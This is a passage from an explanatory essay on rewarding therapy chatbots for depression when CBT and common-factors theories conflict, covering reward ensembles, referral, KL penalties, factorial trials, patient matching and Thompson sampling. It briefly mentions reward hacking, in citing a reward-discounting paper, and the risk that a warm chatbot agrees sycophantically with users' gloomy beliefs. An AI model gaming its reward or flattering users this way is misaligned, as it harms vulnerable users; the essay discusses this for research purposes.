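| Offers sympathy | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Offers sympathy and suggests ringing one friend | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.69 |

The CBT judges hardly disagree, so the question stays first after the penalty. With one judge from each school, the question drops to last and the third reply ranks first. More labels from CBT clinicians would shrink the CBT judges' penalty further, but the disagreement between schools would remain until new evidence changed clinicians' minds.

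The closest method in recent research comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026). It reduces the reward when the model is uncertain and, separately, when three simulated annotators disagree. The reduction for disagreement is meant to capture systematic differences in how people interpret a goal, as well as noise. A therapy developer could replace the annotators with judges from different schools of therapy, such as one that uses Tahir's ACT scale.

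Such an ensemble also has problems. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that when a reward model is trained on choices between pairs of replies, the zero point of its scores is arbitrary for each message. The lowest or median score across several models is therefore meaningless unless training fixes that zero point. Judges built from the same language model may also share its biases, even if their instructions describe different schools of therapy. As with the worst-case rule, the judge for a school with little supporting evidence can cause a good reply to receive a low reward.

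### Asking the person, or referring them

Karwowski and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could also indicate when a system needs more information about the true reward. A chatbot could do something similar during a conversation. Let y₁ be the reply that R1 ranks highest and y₂ the one that R2 does. If the scores share a scale, the chatbot could ask the user whenever

R1(y₁) − R1(y₂) and R2(y₂) − R2(y₁) are both large.

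In the example of the woman and her friends, the two clinicians' scores give differences of 0.6 and 0.5. Both are large, so the chatbot might ask whether she would rather talk about how lonely the past weeks have been or look at whether her friends are really sick of her. If only one difference were large, the chatbot could choose the reply that clinician prefers, because the other clinician would score it only slightly lower than the alternative.

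The chatbot would learn from her answer what she wants and perhaps some other relevant facts, such as whether she finds it hard to trust people, but not which approach relieves depression. Offering the choice may still do some good, since agreement on the tasks of therapy is part of the alliance. A supporter of specific ingredients might worry that someone who avoids difficult subjects will always choose the comfortable option. Asking too often would also be tiresome, so the chatbot might offer the choice once and return to it only if things weren't improving.

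Referring her to a clinician doesn't settle the dispute either, because the clinician will hold one of the theories too. But a clinician can examine her, follow her progress and arrange emergency care.

Referral can also leave people without help. Suppose a chatbot improves depression by 0.3 standard deviations and a clinician by 0.6, but only 40% of the people the chatbot refers ever see a clinician. If the chatbot stops helping the people it refers, their average benefit is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 standard deviations, less than the 0.3 from the chatbot alone. The chatbot should therefore keep helping people while they wait, unless its help is unsafe.

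False alarms worsen the shortage of clinicians. In 97 expert-labelled dialogues, *TherapyGym*'s judge caught 21 of the 26 in which the chatbot failed to address a crisis, but it wrongly flagged 31 others. If each flag sent a user to a clinician, more than half of these referrals would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable when the flag concerns a possible suicide, but not when it concerns a disagreement about whether to ask for evidence.

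Caution during training also has drawbacks. A penalty on disagreement can produce timid replies like those of the bland compromise. When Huang and colleagues raised the safety penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 or 1.0, the total reward often turned negative early on and training became unstable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making AI agents optimise less strongly in general would carry "a significant performance cost" and would probably not be worthwhile.

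### Is the starting model good enough?

KL penalties, early stopping and quantilisation all depend on the starting model behaving acceptably. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, then asks where such a trustworthy heap would come from.

The untrained chatbot in *TherapyGym* was an untrustworthy baseline. Huang and colleagues found that it often fell back on general validation. Clinicians judged that it failed to address serious trouble with daily life in 80% of dialogues and a crisis in 50%. Training reduced these figures to 40% and 20%. Supporters of both theories would want that change, and a strong KL penalty would have limited it.

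General validation is also close to what a simplified version of T2 recommends, so a developer who keeps the chatbot near its starting point favours one side of the dispute, perhaps without having considered the evidence for it.

Correcting a fault takes more optimisation when the better behaviour is rarer. To make a chatbot always do something it already does with probability p, training has to move it by a KL divergence of at least −ln p. That is 1.6 for something it does in 20% of conversations, such as addressing trouble with daily life, and 5.3 for something it does in one conversation in 200. Rarity also limits quantilisation. If the untrained chatbot sets homework in one conversation in 200, picking from the top 10% can raise that to at most one in 20.

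A developer can also begin with a better model. When several language models played the therapist, GPT-5 scored 0.76 on the CTRS and *TherapyGym*'s small model scored 0.29. In another comparison, improving only the small model's instructions raised its score from 0.20 to 0.47, although the search for better instructions also used CTRS marks. Training it to imitate transcripts of human CBT therapists lowered its score to 0.14, so human examples don't guarantee a better starting point. All these scores measure CBT skill, and a supporter of common factors might rank the models differently.

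The developer could also train in two stages. The first would use a weak KL penalty, or none, to correct behaviour that is bad under both theories, such as ignoring a crisis. The second would start from the corrected model and use a strong penalty to limit changes that only one theory supports.

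## Can training reveal which theory is right?

A developer could try to find out which theory is true, as well as hedging between them. A chatbot with thousands of users produces plenty of data, but the data can distinguish T1 from T2 only if the chatbot has treated people in different ways.

### When data can separate two theories

Data can distinguish two theories only if the theories predict different results for what people actually tried. Statisticians call this condition identifiability. Suppose the developer chooses the best hedge and gives every user the structured and warm chatbot from the earlier benefit table. It helps by 0.45 standard deviations whether T1 or T2 is true, so even with results from a million users, the developer would learn nothing about what causes the benefit.

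Comparing the strict protocol with warm support is more informative, because T1 predicts that the protocol will do better by 0.5 and T2 predicts the reverse. The developer has to randomly assign users to the two versions. Comparing a single version against no chatbot is usually less useful, because both theories predict a benefit, as they did for Therabot.

A well-known trial of CBT could not separate the effects of the therapy's components, as Watkins and Newbold explain in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (2020). The psychologist Neil Jacobson and colleagues gave one group of depressed patients only behavioural activation. A second group also learned to question their negative thoughts, and a third worked on their deeper beliefs as well. With 50 patients in each group, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups, and some observers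 concluded that behavioural activation was all that patients needed. But every patient had received behavioural activation, so the trial could not show what it contributed or what questioning thoughts would have done without it.

### How training removes the comparison

Training on one theory can leave the same gap in a chatbot's data. In the earlier example of the four replies, the starting model offered sympathy 60% of the time and asked for evidence 5% of the time. After strong training on the CBT clinician's scores, those figures were 3% and 94%.

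To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between a sympathetic version and a questioning one, the developer needs about 780 people if half get each version, and about 6,700 if only 3% get the sympathetic one. If nobody gets it, the comparison is impossible. The 3% may also be unusual. If the chatbot still offers plain sympathy mainly to the recently bereaved, for example, sympathy would look less effective than it is.

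The results could look like support for T1. Many users would recover, as depressed people often do, and the chatbot would have asked nearly all of them for evidence. A new reward model trained on these conversations would have almost no examples of what happens when the chatbot does something else.

The developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the earlier model and giving it to a random share of users. With a share of 10%, detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 2,200 people.

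### Testing several ingredients at once

A factorial trial randomly assigns each ingredient separately, so that every combination occurs. With two ingredients there are four groups: neither, the first, the second and both. Researchers estimate the average effect of an ingredient by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, so each participant counts towards every estimate. Watkins and Newbold calculated that testing seven parts of CBT in this way would take 736 people, while seven separate trials would take 5,152.

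The largest such study of CBT skills is the Japanese RESiLIENT trial, which Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*. It included 3,936 adults with mild symptoms (an average PHQ-9 score of 8.1). A smartphone app taught them one or two of five skills: behavioural activation, questioning negative thoughts, solving problems step by step, speaking up for oneself, and techniques for insomnia.

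The trial had nine skill groups and three control groups. One control group waited six weeks for treatment. Another read about exercise, nutrition and dental health. The third, called self-check, filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails, as the skill groups did, but learned no skill.

In the main analysis, which used the waiting group as the control, the average effects of the skills ranged from 0.24 standard deviations (speaking up) to 0.38 (behavioural activation). These averages hide a pattern that appears in the table below, which shows how many points PHQ-9 scores had fallen by week 6 in one part of the trial.

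| | Did not learn to question thoughts | Learned to question thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| No behavioural activation | 0.65 | 2.48 |
| Behavioural activation | 2.86 | 2.82 |

People who learned only to question their thoughts gained an extra 1.83 points, but learning this alongside behavioural activation added nothing. The average of these two effects is about 0.9 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, which doesn't describe either group. In all four parts of the trial, the combined effect of two skills was much smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

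The researchers think this happened because every skill group already got the benefits of regular self-monitoring, encouragement and expectation, and a second skill could not add these benefits again. They tested this idea in an analysis they had not planned. They counted the self-check group's advantage over the group that read about health as the nonspecific effect, and any further advantage of a skill group as the effect of the skill.

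| Component | Benefit at week 6 | Benefit at week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonspecific effect | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Behavioural activation | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Questioning thoughts | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Problem solving | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Speaking up for oneself | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Insomnia techniques | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The nonspecific effect had disappeared by week 26, while the effects of the skills lasted and mostly grew. The growth is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.14 at week 6 and 0.17 at week 26. People who had learned two skills were doing slightly better than those who had learned one, by 0.08 standard deviations at week 26.

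Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues argue that these results contradict the Dodo bird verdict. Their best evidence is that only the two programmes that included the insomnia techniques improved sleep more than reading about health did. Features shared by all the programmes can't easily explain that. For depression, the differences between skills are small enough to be due to chance.

A supporter of common factors could reasonably reply that Wampold's model also predicts that the skills would beat self-check. Each skill came with an explanation of why it should help and something healthy to do, and self-check offered neither. Part of what the analysis attributes to specific skills could therefore come from ingredients Wampold considers common.

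### Why similar trials found almost no effect

Two earlier factorial trials gave very different results. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (2022), by Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues, tested an earlier version of the same app by randomly including or leaving out each of five components. Students' depression eased in every group, but no component made a significant difference. The estimated effects ranged from a benefit of 0.04 standard deviations to a harm of 0.06, with margins of error of about 0.12.

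The other trial, IMPROVE-2, tested seven components of online CBT in 767 people with more serious depression. *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 7.8 points. Only one component, training in becoming absorbed in activities, had a significant effect, lowering scores by an extra 0.54 points six months after treatment. Even that may be a false positive, because the researchers tested seven components at two times and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive in each test. They attribute most of the improvement to natural recovery, features common to all the components, and general factors such as positive expectation.

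These results conflict less with RESiLIENT than they seem to. In the student trial, participants got two or three components on average, and only one in 16 of the comparisons behind each estimate involved people who got none of the other four components. In IMPROVE-2, everyone got at least one component and most got three or four. Both trials therefore mainly measured the benefit of adding a skill to other skills, which was also close to zero in the RESiLIENT table.

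On this reading, the first skill helps and further ones add little, at least in the short run. This fits T2 if any credible activity is enough, and it fits T1 if different skills correct the same fault. A developer who tests a new technique on a chatbot that already uses several others could find no benefit, even if the technique would work well alone.

### What an app without a therapist leaves out

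*Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, a later analysis of RESiLIENT, notes that smartphone programmes lack direct interaction with a therapist. No group in the trial had a relationship with a therapist, so the trial could not estimate what that relationship contributes, just as Jacobson's trial could not estimate the effect of behavioural activation. RESiLIENT is good evidence that techniques can help mildly depressed people without a therapist. It does not show how much a good therapist would add, or whether the techniques would still matter once the therapist had built a good relationship.

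One trial has varied how warmly software responds. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,187 adults to a waiting list or one of two versions of a six-week online CBT course. In one version, an animated character responded to what users wrote with sympathetic messages and advice on completing the exercises. In the other, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". The lessons were identical, and participants did not know which version they had.

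The versions did not differ significantly in their effect on depression, but people with the responsive character had 23% higher odds of taking part each week. A further analysis linked taking part to the sympathetic messages but not to the advice. However, the researchers had not assigned the two kinds of message separately, and users who wrote more may have triggered more sympathetic messages. The program was also much simpler than a modern chatbot, so the trial provides little evidence about what sustained, attentive warmth might do.

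### If each theory is right for some patients

The dispute may have no single answer. The closest large comparison of the two theories in ordinary care is *Personalised psychotherapy in primary care* (Bauer-Staeb, Griffith and colleagues, 2023). It used English health service records to compare 14,544 patients who had CBT with 4,725 who had person-centred counselling, which relies heavily on the relationship between therapist and patient. After adjustment for differences between the patients, average PHQ-9 depression scores at the end of treatment differed by only 0.1 points.

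The researchers then built a model to predict which treatment would suit each patient better, and tested it on a separate set of patients. Among the half with the largest predicted differences, those who had received the recommended treatment improved by 1.78 points more than those who had received the other. But the predicted differences were tiny, lying between 0.29 points in favour of CBT and 0.53 in favour of counselling for half of all patients. The treatments were not assigned at random, so the much larger observed gap may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

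Other attempts have also had modest results. *Digital and AI-Enhanced Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* summarises a study of 1,379 patients in which matching people to CBT or psychodynamic therapy brought no significant benefit overall, but did bring a benefit of 0.33 standard deviations in the half with the largest predicted gain. The ISRCTN trial registry lists TherapyMatch-D, a randomised trial of matching. Its algorithm recommends either CBT or person-centred counselling for patients who are predicted to do better with one than the other, probably about 30% of all patients.

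Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2025) also used RESiLIENT's data to build a matching algorithm, described in *Personalised & optimised therapy (POT) algorithm using five cognitive and behavioural skills*. It uses machine learning to predict each person's depression at week 26 under each programme, then recommends the programme with the best prediction. In a simulated trial, following these recommendations was 0.37 standard deviations better than reading about health. That is 35% more than the benefit of giving everyone the best single programme, which works out at about 0.27. The algorithm has not yet been used to choose anyone's treatment, so the researchers call for a new trial. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that in a trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that matches patients to antidepressants, the tool improved patients' outcomes and helped them stay on their medication.

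The RESiLIENT team is now running that trial as part of BEATRICE, a platform trial, which can add new treatments and drop old ones without starting again. *Platform trial of smartphone-based cognitive–behavioural therapy (CBT) for depressive symptoms*, the protocol by Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, also describes plans to test how to help people who aren't improving in the first weeks, what to offer after six months, and an algorithm that changes its recommendations as people respond.

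BEATRICE's main outcome is the total burden of depression, the sum of symptom scores over 12 months. Someone whose score falls from 10 to 6 immediately and stays there accumulates 72 points over 12 monthly measurements, while someone whose score stays at 10 until the last month accumulates 116, although both end at 6. An outcome like this reflects both early relief and lasting improvement, so a developer need not choose which to reward.

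Matching has to be fairly accurate before it beats a good hedge. Suppose some users respond as T1 predicts and the rest as T2 does, with the benefits in the earlier table. An algorithm that identifies a user's type correctly with probability a gives an average benefit of

0.6a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.5a.

This exceeds the 0.45 from the structured and warm version only if a is above 0.7.

### What the answer is worth

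The same table gives an upper limit on what it is worth to learn which theory is true. At a credence of 50% in each theory, the best choice is the structured and warm version, with an expected benefit of 0.45. A developer who knew the truth would choose the strict protocol under T1 or warm support under T2, and get 0.6 either way. The information is therefore worth at most

0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 standard deviations per person,

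or a little under one point on the PHQ-9. Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. Its size depends on what the developer would do without it. At a credence of 90% in T1, the developer would already choose the strict protocol, with an expected benefit of 0.55, so the answer would be worth only 0.05. If nobody could build the structured and warm version, the answer would be worth 0.25 at even credence, because the best remaining option has an expected benefit of 0.35.

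A trial also gives some participants the wrong version. Detecting the difference of 0.5 between the strict protocol and warm support takes 63 people per group. These 126 people would get an average benefit of 0.35 instead of 0.45, a total loss of about 12.6. The next 84 users would make up for this loss, at a gain of 0.15 each.

The actual differences are probably much smaller. If every benefit in the table were a tenth as large, the trial would need about 12,560 people, and it would take about 8,400 later users to make up for it. Those numbers are large for a clinic but not for a company with millions of users.

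### Shifting users towards what works

During a trial, a developer can give more people whichever version is doing better as results arrive, so that fewer are likely to get the worse one. Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines has to try each of them to learn which pays best, but loses money while playing the bad ones.

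Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a simple solution. The developer keeps a range of plausible values for each version's recovery rate. For each new user, software draws a random value from each range and assigns the version with the highest draw. When the result comes in, the developer updates that version's range.

Suppose 50 of the first 100 users of the strict protocol recover, and 40 of the first 100 users of warm support. If the developer started with no opinion about either recovery rate, the strict protocol now has about a 92% chance of being better, so Thompson sampling gives it to the next user with a probability of 92%. This makes CBT techniques more common only as far as the evidence supports doing so, whereas ordinary training on R1 would make them more common whether or not anyone recovered.

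The method is harder to use in therapy than on slot machines. If 500 people join each week and results take eight weeks, the software will assign 4,000 people before the first results arrive. The mix of users may also change. If people with milder depression join later, when most users get the strict protocol, that protocol will appear to work better. The developer should therefore compare people who joined in the same period.

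Thompson sampling also gradually removes the comparison it depends on, though more slowly than training on one theory does. A version that does badly by chance at first may then get so few users that the estimate of its benefit stays inaccurate. Reserving at least 10% of users for each version would limit this, but it would also give some people what is probably the worse treatment.

### An experiment that only an AI could run

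Human therapists can hardly vary warmth and technique independently. A therapist asked to be warm with one patient and reserved with the next knows which patient is getting which manner, may do it badly, and may change other parts of the therapy too, as may have happened in the Vanderbilt II project. A developer can give the same language model different instructions for different users, do this with thousands of people, and then check every transcript.

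The simplest design is a factorial trial with four versions of the chatbot. Each would be either merely polite or attentive and warm, so no user would get a cold chatbot. Each would also either question users' negative beliefs or suggest another healthy activity, such as keeping regular meals and bedtimes, with an equally convincing explanation of why it should help. Without the alternative activity, the trial would not be a fair test of Wampold's model.

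The table gives invented benefits under three theories. The last column assumes that questioning helps only if the user trusts the chatbot.

| Version | T1 | T2 | Technique needs trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, other activity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Polite, questions beliefs | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Warm, other activity | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Warm, questions beliefs | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last version does equally well under all three theories, so the other three versions are needed to tell the theories apart. Detecting an average effect of 0.3 for each ingredient would take about 350 people, or 540 if 35% dropped out. Showing that questioning works only alongside warmth would take four times as many people, because it means comparing two differences, each based on half the participants.

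Before looking at outcomes, the researchers would have to confirm that they had varied the two ingredients separately. Raters who didn't know the instructions could score samples from each version for warmth and for technique. This check might fail, because empathy and technique rose together in Tahir's model. Warmth can also come with sycophancy. If the warm version agreed with users' gloomy beliefs more often, the trial would be testing agreement as well as warmth.

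If the check succeeded, the results would also show how many PHQ-9 points each ingredient is worth, which was missing from the earlier formula for combining rewards.

### Objections to the experiment

People in distress should not become subjects of an experiment just because they opened an app. The developer would need their consent, but telling them which version they had could change what they expected from it. To avoid this, So and colleagues told both groups only that their course used "the latest technology". Researchers could be more open and explain that the versions differ in manner and exercises, without revealing who gets which. Those who agree to take part may still differ from other users.

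Crises are a more serious problem. A chatbot should respond to a suicidal user in the best way anyone knows, so that part of its behaviour must be the same in every version. The study by So and colleagues excluded people with severe suicidal thoughts. RESiLIENT excluded some people at risk and still recorded repeated warnings of worsening depression and suicidal thoughts for 39 users, too few to compare the groups. An experiment like this could therefore show what helps most users but reveal little about those in the greatest danger.

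A short trial could also favour the wrong theory. If RESiLIENT had stopped at week 6, the nonspecific effect would have looked as large as the effect of questioning thoughts. The effect of warmth might fade in the same way, or warmth might matter more later by keeping people in treatment. Following participants for six months or a year would help, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

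Finally, warmth from an AI may be a different ingredient from warmth from a person. The "real relationship" in Wampold's account is with someone who cares, and a user may find a chatbot's sympathy pleasant while knowing that nobody is behind it. If the warm versions did no better, a supporter of common factors could fairly say that the trial had never included the ingredient that matters. That would defend T2 as a theory of human therapy, but it would not justify rewarding warmth in a chatbot, because the developer needs to know what helps people when a chatbot does it.
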